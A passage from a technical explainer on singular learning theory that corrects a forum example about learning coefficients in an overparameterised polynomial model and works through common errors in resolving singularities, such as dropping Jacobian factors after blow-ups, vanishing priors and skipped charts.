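f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The training data are the single point (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse considers the constant function the simplest of the five. He says x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave the function unchanged around x⁴ than around 1.

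The formula originally had θ₁ as the constant term and the product of five parameters multiplying x⁴, and the post already named x⁴ as the function with the lowest λ. A commenter objected that the constant solution had "14 local degrees of freedom" and by far the lowest λ. Skalse agreed that the parameters were the wrong way round, and he reversed them. He still named x⁴ as the function with the lowest λ, but that conclusion now depends on a different count of free directions.

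### Five squares, whichever function is true

The post and its replies don't give a value for λ, and the calculations here don't come from them. One way to read the example is to treat each of the five functions in turn as the true function, with enough data to identify it. The calculations assume normal noise with variance 1, inputs that take at least five different values, and a uniform prior on [−2, 2] for each parameter.

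Call the five coefficients c₁ = θ₁, c₂ = θ₂θ₃ and so on up to c₅, the product of five parameters, and let c_j* be their true values. K is half the expected squared difference between two polynomials of degree at most four. Such a difference can't vanish at five inputs unless it is zero everywhere, so K lies between constant multiples of

(c₁ − c₁*)² + (c₂ − c₂*)² + … + (c₅ − c₅*)².

No parameter appears in two of these squares, so the sum rule applies. In each of the five cases, one coefficient is 1 and the other four are 0.

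- If c_j* = 0, the square is a product of j squared parameters. This is already in normal crossing form, and every ratio is 1/2, so the square contributes λ = 1/2 and has multiplicity j.
- If c_j* = 1, none of the factors is zero near a solution. The product can then replace one of its factors as a coordinate, so the square contributes λ = 1/2 and has multiplicity 1.

Every coefficient contributes 1/2, so λ = 5/2 for all five functions, and only the multiplicity m differs. When θ₁ is the nonzero coefficient, m − 1 = 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. When the nonzero coefficient is the product of five parameters, m − 1 = 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

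| Nonzero coefficient | Function, first version | Function, current version | Free directions within that coefficient | Free directions at the most degenerate solution | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 1 | x⁴ | 0 | 14 | 5/2 | 11 |
| θ₂θ₃ | x | x³ | 1 | 13 | 5/2 | 10 |
| θ₄θ₅θ₆ | x² | x² | 2 | 13 | 5/2 | 9 |
| θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀ | x³ | x | 3 | 13 | 5/2 | 8 |
| θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ | x⁴ | 1 | 4 | 13 | 5/2 | 7 |

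In the first version, the −(m − 1) log log n term of the free energy favours the constant over x⁴ by 4 log log n, and in the current version it favours x⁴ by the same amount. So the current post ranks the two functions correctly, but they differ in m, not in λ. This gap changes the probability that the model assigns to the data by a factor of (log n)⁴, whereas a gap of only 1/2 in λ would change it by a factor of √n.

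### What the two counts leave out

The post did not show how its first version arrived at x⁴. One way to get x⁴ is to count only the directions that leave a nonzero product unchanged. Five parameters with product 1 can move in four such directions, while θ₁ = 1 can't move at all, so x⁴ appears to have more freedom than the constant.

That count ignores the coefficients that are zero. A product of j parameters is zero whenever one factor is zero, which leaves the other j − 1 free. For the constant function in the first version, the four zero products leave 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 free parameters. For x⁴ they leave 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and the nonzero product adds the four that the count did include. Both functions have a ten-dimensional set of solutions in a fifteen-dimensional space, because each of the five coefficients imposes one condition, whether its true value is 0 or 1. Half the difference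 between fifteen and ten is 5/2.

The commenter's count has the opposite fault. If θ₁ = 1 and the other fourteen parameters are zero, any one of the fourteen can move alone without changing the function, but θ₂ and θ₃ can't both move. This is the crossing-valleys mistake again. The Hessian has rank 1 at this point, so half the rank is 1/2 instead of 5/2. The commenter was right that x⁴ did not have the lowest λ in the first version, but the constant didn't either.

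We can check the volumes in a three-parameter model, f(x) = θ₁x + θ₂θ₃. The function x requires θ₁ = 1 and θ₂θ₃ = 0, and the constant 1 requires θ₁ = 0 and θ₂θ₃ = 1. Counting null directions at the most degenerate solution gives two for x and one for the constant, which suggests λ = 1/2 for x and λ = 1 for the constant. The sum rule gives λ = 1 for both, with m = 2 for x and m = 1 for the constant.

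We compare the prior probability that both coefficients lie within δ of their true values. The condition on θ₁ has probability δ/2 in both cases, so the comparison depends only on the condition on θ₂θ₃.

| δ | Probability that θ₂θ₃ is within δ of 0 | Probability that θ₂θ₃ is within δ of 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0175 | 0.0035 | 5.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00029 | 0.000035 | 8.4 |

K is of order δ², so if the two values of λ differed by 1/2, the ratio would grow by a factor of 100 between the two rows. It grows by a factor of 1.7, which comes from the logarithmic factor that appears when m = 2.

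### One data point as the whole truth

The other reading takes the data point literally. Suppose that every input is 1 and the true mean there is 1. Then all five functions are true at once, along with every other polynomial in the model that passes through (1, 1), and

K = ½(θ₁ + θ₂θ₃ + θ₄θ₅θ₆ + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ − 1)².

We can replace the coordinate θ₁ with s, the expression in brackets, just as we replaced x with x − y² in the parabola example. Then K = s²/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every solution.

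Counting directions works here because the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension 14, and one can move along it in all fourteen directions together. The count is the same at the polynomials x⁴ and 1, so λ is 1/2 at both and gives no reason to favor either. The order of the parameters in the formula doesn't matter, since every power of x equals 1 at x = 1. Skalse's original data point was (0, 0), which he later changed to (1, 1). With the original point, the first version of the formula gives K = θ₁²/2, and λ is again 1/2 everywhere.

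When λ and m are the same at every solution, the learner's preference depends on how the prior spreads over the surface. In the three-parameter model, fitting (1, 1) requires θ₁ = 1 − θ₂θ₃, and the remaining weight is uniform in θ₂ and θ₃. The ratios of 5.0 and 8.4 therefore carry over, and a learner that has seen only this data point gives that much more weight to functions near x than to functions near 1. In the fifteen-parameter model, the corresponding ratio between x⁴ and 1 grows like (log 1/δ)⁴. The current version of Skalse's model therefore favours x⁴, as he says, though this preference doesn't show up in λ at the solutions of this one-point problem.

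### A low λ for the less simple function

In a comment on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, noted that many parameters encode the zero function and many encode x⁴, and wrote that without more thought he was not sure which had the lower λ. He was discussing the first version. Both functions have λ = 5/2, with m = 11 for the zero function and m = 7 for x⁴. He then set the example aside and granted the general claim that some model gives the zero function a higher λ than x².

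The one-parameter model f(x) = (1 + w³)x, with normal noise of variance 1 and inputs whose mean square is 1, is enough to illustrate the general claim.

- If the truth is f(x) = x, the true parameter is w = 0 and K = w⁶/2, so λ = 1/6.
- If the truth is f(x) = 0, the true parameter is w = −1 and K = (1 + w³)²/2. The derivative of 1 + w³ at −1 is 3, so K is close to 9(w + 1)²/2 and λ = 1/2.

The zero function is simpler than x by any ordinary standard, but its λ is three times as large. The slope 1 + w³ is within 0.001 of 1 on an interval of w of length 0.2, but within 0.001 of 0 on an interval of length only 0.00067. Under a uniform prior, the model is therefore 300 times as likely to be that close to x as to the zero function. Neither solution has any free directions, so counting them doesn't reveal this difference.

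If f(x) = w³x instead, the values swap, with λ = 1/6 for the zero function and 1/2 for x. The two models express the same functions, all the lines through the origin, and differ only in how w encodes them. Skalse's wider point, that a low λ need not mean a simple function, still holds after his example is corrected, because λ also depends on the encoding. In the comments he calls it a type error to describe a function as having a low λ without specifying the model.

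Skalse also wrote that the theory "abstracts away from both the prior and the parameter-function map", the map that takes each parameter to the function it encodes. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ depends on the true distribution, the prior and that map, so the theory does account for the map. The one-parameter models support this, since changing the map changed λ. But Watanabe's theorems hold for every map that meets their conditions, so they can't by themselves show which maps give simple functions a low λ. That requires a calculation for the particular model, and Skalse's objection applies to arguments that omit it.

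The prior also affects λ. Suppose each of the fifteen parameters has a uniform prior on [−1, 1] instead of [−2, 2], and assume again that there is enough data to identify the function. A product of k parameters can then equal 1 only at corners of the region, where every factor is 1 or −1. Near such a corner, the product is about 1 minus the sum of the k distances to the boundary, so all k distances must be small and the squared term contributes k/2 to λ instead of 1/2. In the current version of the formula, λ then rises from 5/2 for x⁴ through 3, 7/2 and 4 to 9/2 for the constant. The post's claim that x⁴ has the lowest λ is therefore correct with this prior, but because of the boundary, not the number of free directions.

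Foré also pointed out that the expected error of Bayesian prediction, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is about λ/n for large n. With the wider prior, that is 5/(2n) for each of the five functions. An ordinary polynomial regression with five coefficients has the same λ, so for large n the extra parameters in Skalse's model don't change the leading error. Skalse expected his model to generalize worse than a machine without them, but he was asking about small amounts of data, where λ/n need not be accurate.

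### Why a neural network may behave differently

Another commenter under Skalse's post suspected that the example was pathological because its symmetries are "generic", meaning they are present throughout parameter space. Doubling θ₂ and halving θ₃ never changes the function, and similar rescalings work for the longer products. The commenter expected the more interesting symmetries of neural networks to be local, present only at some weights. For instance, if a network computes a piecewise linear function, two neighbouring pieces can lie on the same line. The breakpoint between them can then move along the line without changing the function, which it can't do when the slopes differ.

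The calculation supports this diagnosis. The rescalings form a group of dimension 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 at every parameter. Subtracting this from the 15 parameters and halving gives (15 − 10)/2 = 5/2, which is λ for all five functions.

The one-neuron network f(x) = a·tanh(bx) has a local symmetry. If the truth is the zero function, K lies between constant multiples of a²b² near a = b = 0, and λ = 1/2. If the truth is tanh(x), the Hessian is invertible at both true parameters, a = b = 1 and a = b = −1, so λ = 1. The simpler function has the lower λ because setting a to zero makes b irrelevant, while computing tanh(x) fixes both weights. In the polynomial model, by contrast, a product of two parameters has one free direction whether it equals 0 or 1, so a zero coefficient doesn't lower λ.

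Carroll also replied, calling the polynomial example pathological and saying he expected λ to correlate reasonably well in practice with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Skalse agreed on both counts for neural networks, but objected that the theorems do not establish this correlation, so it has to be assumed separately. Murfet distinguished the question of how models with too many parameters can generalize at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. He thought the theory came close to answering the first but was far from answering the second. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

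## Leaving out the Jacobian factor after a blow-up

A reader commenting on *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* asked which map g would put K = w₁² + w₂² into the normal crossing form that Hironaka's theorem guarantees. K isn't already in that form, because it vanishes only at the origin, while a product of powers of the coordinates vanishes along a whole line.

One blow-up at the origin is enough. Write x and y for the two parameters and set x = u, y = uv. Then

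K = u²(1 + v²) and dx dy = |u| du dv.

The factor 1 + v² is positive, so u has exponent 2 in K and 1 in the Jacobian factor, which gives the ratio (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The other chart, x = uv and y = u, gives the same ratio. So λ = 1, which agrees with the sum rule and with Ganev, who works out both charts.

A learner who uses only the exponent of K gets λ = 1/2. But the set where K < ε is a disc of area πε, which shrinks by a factor of 100 when ε does. If λ were 1/2, the area would shrink by a factor of only 10.

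Polar coordinates also show where the factor |u| comes from. In these coordinates, K is exactly r² and dx dy = |r| dr dθ. Setting u = r cos θ and v = tan θ gives the same blow-up, so |u| corresponds to the familiar r in r dr dθ.

Carroll's post gives two formulas for λ. The short one, the minimum of 1/(2k_j), applies when K is in normal crossing form in its original coordinates and the prior is uniform. The long one, given with Hironaka's theorem, includes the exponents h_j of the Jacobian factor. Both are correct, but using the short one after a blow-up gives the wrong answer. Furman's Problem 5 also gives the short formula, for a prior that doesn't vanish, and then mentions that a change of variables can bring any model to normal crossing form locally. The condition on the prior fails after the blow-up, because the density in the new coordinates includes the Jacobian factor |u|, which vanishes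 at u = 0.

A search of course notes, errata and forum answers found no examples of someone leaving out the Jacobian factor. The closest case is the reader's question, which is about the map rather than the factor.

### The factor in the zeta integral

The chart x = u, y = uv with |u| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 1 covers the part of the square where |y| ≤ |x|. Over that part, up to the constant prior density, the zeta function is

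∫∫ (x² + y²)^z dx dy = ∫∫ u^(2z) (1 + v²)^z |u| du dv = C(z)/(z + 1),

where C(z) is the integral of (1 + v²)^z over v from −1 to 1. Since C(−1) = π/2, the pole at z = −1 is real, and λ = 1. Without |u| the integral over u is 2/(2z + 1), with a pole at −1/2.

At z = −3/4, the original integral in polar coordinates over the unit disc is 2π∫₀¹ r^(−3/2) r dr = 4π. Since it converges there, it has no pole to the right of −3/4, and so none at −1/2.

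A small rectangle with sides du and dv in the chart corresponds to a sliver of the plane with width du and height |u| dv. As u goes to zero, the slivers collapse, and the line u = 0 maps to the origin. Without the factor |u|, rectangles near that line count at full size. For ε = 10⁻⁴, the part of the disc with |y| ≤ |x| has area 0.00016, while the corresponding region of the chart has area 0.035 in the coordinates u and v. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the areas are 0.0000016 and 0.0035, so the ratio grows from about 220 to about 2,200.

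K has only one true parameter, which corresponds to the whole set u = 0 in the chart, where v gives the direction of approach to it. Treating u = 0 as a set of distinct true parameters, with v as a free direction, again gives the wrong answer of 1/2, which is half the codimension of that set.

### A sum of d squares

For K = x₁² + … + x_d², one chart of the blow-up sets x₁ = u and x_j = u v_j for the other coordinates, so

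K = u²(1 + v₂² + … + v_d²).

Ganev states that the Jacobian factor is |u|^(d−1) and leaves the proof as an exercise. The matrix of partial derivatives has first row (1, 0, …, 0), and each later row j has v_j in the first column, u in column j and zeros elsewhere. This matrix is triangular, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, u^(d−1). The ratio for u is therefore (d − 1 + 1)/2 = d/2. The other charts differ only in which coordinate takes the role of u, so λ = d/2, as expected for a regular model.

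Leaving out the Jacobian factor gives λ = 1/2 for every d. But λ is at least r/2, where r is the rank of the Hessian. Here r = d, so 1/2 is too small whenever d is 2 or more. With ten parameters and a million data points, the penalty λ log n is 69 for the correct λ of 5, but 6.9 for the incorrect λ of 1/2.

In the exponent d − 1, d is the number of coordinates blown up, which can be smaller than the number of parameters. Suppose a model has parameters x, y and z, and K = x² + y². If we blow up the line x = y = 0, the Jacobian factor is |u| and λ = 1. Using |u|² because there are three parameters would give 3/2, which is too large.

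### Keeping only the last of several factors

The function K = x² + y⁴ needs two blow-ups, and each contributes a Jacobian factor. The sum rule already gave λ = 3/4 for it, so the blow-up calculation can be checked against that value.

Blow up the origin first. In chart A, where x = u and y = uv, we get K = u²(1 + u²v⁴), which is already in normal crossing form. In chart B, where x = uv and y = u, we get K = u²(u² + v²). The bracket vanishes at u = v = 0, so chart B needs a second blow-up at that point, which splits it into two charts:

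- In chart B1, u = s and v = st, so K = s⁴(1 + t²).
- In chart B2, u = st and v = s, so K = s⁴t²(1 + t²).

The first blow-up gives dx dy = |u| du dv, and the second gives du dv = |s| ds dt. The total Jacobian factor is therefore |u||s|. We have to rewrite u in terms of s and t, just as we did in K, which gives s² in chart B1 and s²|t| in chart B2.

| Chart | x and y | K | Total factor, up to sign | Ratios with the total factor | Ratios with the last factor only |
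|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | u and uv | u²(1 + u²v⁴) | u | 1 for u | 1 for u |
| B1 | s²t and s | s⁴(1 + t²) | s² | 3/4 for s | 1/2 for s |
| B2 | s²t and st | s⁴t²(1 + t²) | s²t | 3/4 for s, 1 for t | 1/2 for s, 1/2 for t |

The total Jacobian factor gives λ = (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 and m = 1. Using only the last factor wrongly gives λ = 1/2, and also m = 2 because s and t tie in chart B2. Leaving out both factors would lower the ratio for s to 1/4.

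The Hessian of x² + y⁴ has rank r = 1, so the lower bound λ ≥ r/2 rules out 1/4 but not 1/2. The remainder y⁴ is not identically zero, so λ must be greater than 1/2.

Differentiating the final expressions for x and y gives the whole Jacobian factor at once, with no need to track a separate factor for each blow-up. In chart B1, x = s²t and y = s. The partial derivatives with respect to s and t are 2st and s² for x, and 1 and 0 for y, so the determinant is −s².

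The Jacobian factor from the last blow-up tends to differ more from the total factor when there are more blow-ups. Ganev resolves the cusp x³ + y² with three blow-ups. This function takes negative values, so it can't be a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but the method is the same, with (h + 1) divided by the exponent of the function itself. In one of the final charts, x = s²t and y = s³t², and the function is s⁶t³(1 + t). The total Jacobian factor is s⁴t², so the ratio for s is (4 + 1)/6 = 5/6, which is the threshold. Using only the factor from the last blow-up, |s|, would give 2/6 = 1/3.

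### Blow-ups that weren't needed

Ganev introduces the Jacobian factor with functions that are already in normal crossing form and need no blow-up. For example, K = x²y² has λ = 1/2 by inspection. Blowing up the origin anyway gives u⁴v² in the chart x = u, y = uv. Repeating the substitution gives s⁶t², and a third round gives an eighth power. Without the Jacobian factors, the computed λ falls from 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/6, then 1/8, even though the model and prior are unchanged.

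The total Jacobian factors in these charts have exponents 1, 2 and 3, so the ratios are 2/4, 3/6 and 4/8, all equal to 1/2. Ganev calls the Jacobian factor the "cost" of a blow-up. Blowing up d coordinates adds their exponents in K, and dividing the sum by h + 1 = d gives their average. This average can't exceed the largest original exponent, so an unnecessary blow-up never lowers λ.

### Priors that vanish at the true parameter

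A prior that vanishes at a true parameter also adds to the exponents h_j. Watanabe's definition of the threshold assumes a positive prior density, but Lin also allows densities that vanish, partly because a change of variables multiplies the density by the Jacobian factor. The ratio is (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) in either case.

Let K = w² on [−1, 1], with prior density |w| instead of the uniform 1/2. The prior probability that K < ε is then ε instead of √ε, so λ rises from 1/2 to 1. The formula gives the same value, (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

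If K = x² + y² and the prior is uniform on the unit disc, then the distance r from the origin has density 2r, and K = r². The probability that K < ε is ε whether we compute it in (x, y) or in r. The Jacobian factor of a blow-up thus acts like a prior that puts little weight near u = 0.

If the density is proportional to |w|^h, then λ = (h + 1)/2, which grows without limit as h grows. The rule that λ is at most d/2 therefore requires a prior that is positive at some true parameter. A footnote in *singular learning theory exercises*, a posting of Furman's problem set, equates λ with the threshold of K if the prior is "supported along the true parameter set". This is correct if "supported" means positive. In the usual mathematical sense, however, the support of the density |w| includes 0, but λ is 1 instead of 1/2.

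When there are many true parameters, a prior that vanishes at only one of them may leave λ unchanged. For K = x²y² and a density proportional to x² + y², the zeta function is a multiple of 1/((2z + 1)(2z + 3)). The largest pole is still −1/2, because the prior is positive on both axes away from the origin. But the pole is now simple, so m falls from 2 to 1.

Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians do use, vanishes at singular parameters because its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix. For the normal model with mean w³, the Fisher information is 9w⁴, so the density is proportional to w². If the true mean is 0, K = w⁶/2 and λ = (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2, whereas a uniform prior gives 1/6. Watanabe, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, finds that under Jeffreys' prior the stochastic complexity (in effect, the free energy)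 has the same form as the Bayesian information criterion, which means λ = d/2 and m = 1.

Jeffreys' prior raises λ for the zero function in the one-neuron network a·tanh(bx). K behaves like a²b² there, and a uniform prior gives λ = 1/2. The derivatives of the output with respect to a and b are tanh(bx) and ax/cosh²(bx). Expanding both for small b shows that the square root of the Fisher determinant behaves like |a||b|³ if the inputs take enough different values. Under Jeffreys' prior, the ratios are therefore (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (3 + 1)/2 = 2 for b, so λ = 1 and m = 1. The zero function then has the same λ as tanh(x), rather than a lower one. Watanabe considers this prior useful for model selection but not for generalization, where a positive prior gives a much smaller error.

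Some singular models have no Jeffreys' prior. For the normal model with mean ab, the determinant of the Fisher information matrix is zero at every parameter, so there's no density to normalize.

### Smooth changes of variables

In Problem 17, Furman asks the reader to prove that λ and m don't change under a diffeomorphism, a smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse. The proof compares the volume of the set where K < ε in the old coordinates with the volume of the corresponding set in the new ones. The old volume is the integral of the Jacobian factor over the new set. Near a true parameter, the Jacobian factor of a diffeomorphism lies between two positive constants, c₁ and c₂. The old volume is therefore between c₁ and c₂ times the new one, so both give the same λ and m.

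Leaving out the Jacobian factor is therefore harmless after a diffeomorphism. Furman's argument does not extend to blow-ups, because the factor |u| has no positive lower bound near the exceptional set, where K vanishes. A learner used to dropping the factor after a diffeomorphism may wrongly drop it after a blow-up too.

Many calculations use both blow-ups and changes of variable with Jacobian factor 1. Ganev works through K = (ab + c)² + 3a²b⁴, a multiple of an example in Watanabe's textbook. Replacing c with q = ab + c has Jacobian factor 1 and gives K = q² + 3a²b⁴. Near a point on the a-axis with a ≠ 0, K behaves like x² + y⁴. Two blow-ups of q = b = 0, each with Jacobian factor |s|, turn K into s⁴(t² + 3a²) with a total factor of s², so the ratio is 3/4. Ganev also finds 3/4 at the origin and 1 on the rest of the b-axis, so λ = 3/4.

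In Problem 17, Furman gives the sine function as a diffeomorphism from (−π/2, π/2) to (−1, 1) and asks why it stops being one when the interval includes −π/2. The slope of the sine is zero there, so the slope of its inverse is infinite.

Let a parameter p be uniform on [−1, 1] and let K = (p + 1)², so the true parameter is p = −1 and λ = 1/2. Put p = sin w and let δ = w + π/2 be the distance from the endpoint w = −π/2. For small δ, p + 1 is about δ²/2, so K is about δ⁴/4. Using only this exponent and leaving out the Jacobian factor gives the wrong value, λ = 1/4. The Jacobian factor cos w is about δ, and including it gives the correct value, λ = (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

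Leaving out the Jacobian factor gives the learning coefficient of a different model, one with a uniform prior on the new coordinates. For example, a two-dimensional normal model with identity covariance and mean (u, uv) has K = u²(1 + v²)/2 when the true mean is zero. If u and v are uniform on [−1, 1], every point with u = 0 is a true parameter, and λ = 1/2. The model with mean (x, y) and a uniform prior on x and y has λ = 1. The two models have the same K under the substitution x = u, y = uv, but a uniform prior on u and v puts far more weight near the true mean.

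## Missing a chart, or stopping the blow-ups too early

Take a normal model with variance 1, two parameters x and y, and mean f = y² − x³, and let the true mean be 0. Up to the factor ½,

K = f² = (y² − x³)².

The true parameters form a cusp, a curve whose two arms meet in a sharp point at the origin. Near any other point on the curve, f can serve as a coordinate, so K = f² gives a local learning coefficient of 1/2. At the origin it is 5/12, which is smaller, so λ = 5/12, with m = 1.

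Finding 5/12 takes three blow-ups. The first two each produce one finished chart and one that needs another blow-up. A learner who drops an unfinished chart, or who reads off the exponents before the third blow-up, gets 1/2. That value is easy to believe because it is correct at every other point on the curve.

### A chart that looks finished

Blow up the origin and begin with the chart x = uv, y = u. Then

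f = u²(1 − uv³), with Jacobian factor |u|.

On the exceptional set u = 0 the bracket equals 1, so near it K is u⁴ times a positive function, and the ratio for u is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. This chart needs no more blow-ups. It can seem enough on its own, because it covers the whole plane except the x-axis, which has no area.

But the arms of the cusp enter the origin along the x-axis. In the chart they lie on uv³ = 1, so v is unbounded as u goes to zero. The ratio 1/2 describes K only over a bounded range of v. The range |v| ≤ 1 is the region |x| ≤ |y|, where the set K < ε has area about 2√ε. At ε = 10⁻⁶ that is 0.002, out of a total of 0.021 for the square |x|, |y| ≤ 1. At ε = 10⁻¹² it is less than 3% of the total.

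The other chart, x = u and y = uv, contains the missing direction. There

f = u²(v² − u), again with factor |u|.

The parabola u = v² is tangent to the exceptional set u = 0 at u = v = 0, so this chart needs another blow-up. If you read off the exponents without it, you get 2/4 for u and 1/2 for the bracket, so the answer is 1/2 again.

### Three lines through one point

Blow up the point u = v = 0. The chart u = s, v = st gives f = s³(st² − 1) with total factor s². The ratio is 3/6 = 1/2, and the chart is finished. The chart u = st, v = s gives

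f = s³t²(s − t), with total factor s²|t|.

So K = s⁶t⁴(s − t)², and the ratios are 3/6 for s, 2/4 for t and 1/2 for s − t. K is now a product of powers of linear factors, and every ratio so far, in every chart, equals 1/2.

This is still not normal crossing form, because the lines s = 0, t = 0 and s = t all pass through the origin and two coordinates have only two axes. The multiplicity is also a sign of the error, since three tied ratios at one point would give m = 3, but with two parameters m can't exceed 2.

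Blowing up this point with s = p and t = pq gives

f = p⁶q²(1 − q), with total factor p⁴|q|.

The ratio for p is (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12. The four finished charts are:

| Chart | x and y | f | Total factor, up to sign | Ratios for K = f² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | uv and u | u²(1 − uv³) | u | 1/2 for u |
| B | s and s²t | s³(st² − 1) | s² | 1/2 for s |
| C | p²q and p³q | p⁶q²(1 − q) | p⁴q | 5/12 for p, 1/2 for q and for 1 − q |
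| D | p²q and p³q² | p⁶q³(q − 1) | p⁴q² | 5/12 for p, 1/2 for q and for q − 1 |

Chart D gave the threshold 5/6 for Ganev's cusp x³ + y², which is the same curve reflected. Squaring the function doubles the exponents and halves the threshold.

The drop from 1/2 to 5/12 comes from how exponents add. Suppose several lines cross at a point of the plane. Let N be the sum of their exponents in K and H the sum of their exponents in the Jacobian factor. Blowing up the point produces a new coordinate with ratio (H + 2)/N. With two lines, whose Jacobian exponents are h₁ and h₂, H + 2 equals (h₁ + 1) + (h₂ + 1), so the new ratio lies between the two old ones and can't lower the minimum. A third line adds its exponents to N and H, but the 2 stays the same. In the cusp, the old ratios are 3/6, 2/4 and 1/2. Their numerators add up to 6 and their denominators to 12, but the new numerator is one less than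 that sum, so the new ratio is 5/12.

The same thing can happen before any blow-up. A normal model with mean xy(x − y) and true mean 0 has K = x²y²(x − y)² up to a constant. Each factor alone gives 1/2, but blowing up the origin gives 2/6 = 1/3. *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds* (2024) derives the threshold and multiplicity for hyperplane arrangements. Stopping at a triple crossing is sometimes harmless. For K = x¹⁰y²(x − y)², the factor x gives 1/10 and the blow-up gives the larger ratio 1/7, so λ = 1/10.

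### Checking 5/12 by area

The substitution x = ε^(1/6) x′, y = ε^(1/4) y′ multiplies both y² and x³ by ε^(1/2), so it multiplies K by ε. It multiplies areas by ε^(1/6 + 1/4) = ε^(5/12), so over the whole plane the set K < ε has exactly ε^(5/12) times the area of the set K < 1. The area of K < 1 is finite (about 7.96) because the strips along the two arms narrow like x^(−3/2).

A prior on the square from −1 to 1 cuts off the ends of the strips, which removes an area of about 4√ε. This shrinks faster than ε^(5/12), so the exponent doesn't change. The area left in the square falls from about 0.021 at ε = 10⁻⁶ to 0.000076 at ε = 10⁻¹², a factor of 280. With an exponent of 5/12, the factor would be 316 once the removed area is negligible, compared with 1,000 for an exponent of 1/2.

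The Newton polygon gives the same value more quickly. The monomials of K sit at (0, 4), (3, 2) and (6, 0), and the diagonal meets the line through them at (δ, δ) with δ = 12/5. The edge polynomial (1 − z)² has a root of multiplicity 2, which is less than 12/5, so we can trust the value 1/δ = 5/12.

Estimating λ by sampling may not catch the mistake, because 1/2 is only a fifth larger than 5/12. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compared sampling estimates with exact values for small polynomial networks, using one fixed set of sampler settings. Every estimate was too low, by 9.7% to 75.2%.

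### The test for stopping

Blow-ups can stop when, at every point of the exceptional set and in coordinates centred there, K is in normal crossing form and the Jacobian factor is a monomial times a nonvanishing function. In the plane, this means that at most two curves pass through any point and they cross at a nonzero angle. Kurumadani's definition of the threshold includes this requirement, as it takes an infimum over all points of the resolved zero set.

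For chart C, the exceptional set consists of the lines p = 0 and q = 0.

- At p = q = 0, the factor 1 − q equals 1, so f is p⁶q² times a nonvanishing function.
- At p = 0, q = 1, let r = 1 − q. Then f = p⁶r times q², and q² is close to 1.
- At every other point, only p or only q is zero, and the rest of f is nonzero.

Ganev goes through the same kinds of points for x³ + y². The point q = 1, where the arms of the cusp now cross the exceptional set, is easy to forget because it isn't at the chart's origin.

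An unfinished point can also lie away from every chart's origin. Tilt the cusp by replacing y with y − x, so that f = (y − x)² − x³. This change has a smooth inverse, so λ is still 5/12. After one blow-up the charts give

u²((v − 1)² − u) and u²((1 − v)² − uv³).

The bracket equals 1 at the origin of both charts, so a learner who uses both charts but checks only their origins gets 1/2. The point that still needs blowing up is at v = 1, the direction of the line y = x. Setting v = 1 + w in the left chart gives u²(w² − u), the same tangency as before.

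### When symmetry justifies skipping a chart

Swapping x and y leaves K = x² + y² unchanged and exchanges the two charts, so both charts give the same value and a learner needs to compute only one. The function x² + y⁴ has no such symmetry, and its chart x = u, y = uv gives 1, although λ = 3/4. It is symmetric under x → −x and y → −y, but these map each chart to itself. A learner can therefore use them to restrict the calculation to positive u and v, but not to skip a chart.

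Skipping a chart by symmetry requires the prior to share the symmetry of K, at least where the prior vanishes. Let K = x²y² and let the prior density be proportional to |x|. The coordinate y has ratio 1/2, so λ = 1/2. If we blow up the origin anyway and keep only the chart x = uv, y = u, then K = u⁴v² and the density times the Jacobian factor is u²|v|. The ratios are 3/4 for u and 1 for v, so this chart gives 3/4. The other chart gives the correct value of 1/2, though it seems redundant if we consider only the symmetry of K.

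In the plane, there is another way to justify omitting a chart. The exceptional set is a single closed curve, and each chart covers all of it except one point. After finishing one chart, a learner needs to check the other only at its origin. If the remaining factor of K is nonzero there, that point adds no new ratio. The 2026 paper *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* makes a similar check in a toy example and drops one of the two substitutions because it "does not add extra points". For the cusp, however, the one point missing from chart A is the point that needs the further blow-ups.

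Blowing up a point in d variables takes d charts, and one chart misses far more than a single point when d is 3 or more. It misses every direction in which its chosen coordinate is zero. Take K = x² + y² + z⁴, for which the sum rule gives λ = 5/4. Swapping x and y makes one of their two charts redundant, but the z-chart is different. The x-chart gives (2 + 1)/2 = 3/2, which happens to equal d/2, the value for a regular model. In the z-chart,

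K = u²(v² + w² + u²), with factor u².

Another blow-up at the origin of this chart gives s⁴ times a positive function with factor s⁴, and (4 + 1)/4 = 5/4.

Blowing up a point in one chart replaces that chart with d new ones, so n such blow-ups give 1 + n(d − 1) charts. The cusp has two parameters and takes three blow-ups, which gives four charts. Three blow-ups at points in a ten-parameter model would give 28.

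### Why omissions only make λ too large

Leaving out a chart, or a blow-up that would have produced a new coordinate, gives an upper bound for λ, as long as the remaining ratios are read off correctly. Near a typical point where one factor vanishes, the other factors are nonzero, so K is a power of one coordinate times a positive function. The volume of the part of the set K < ε near that point shrinks with exactly the exponent (h + 1)/(2k). The full set contains this part, so λ can't be larger than that ratio. The coefficient λ is the minimum of these ratios, and leaving some out can only raise the minimum or keep it the same. The same reasoning applies to true parameters left out of the search.

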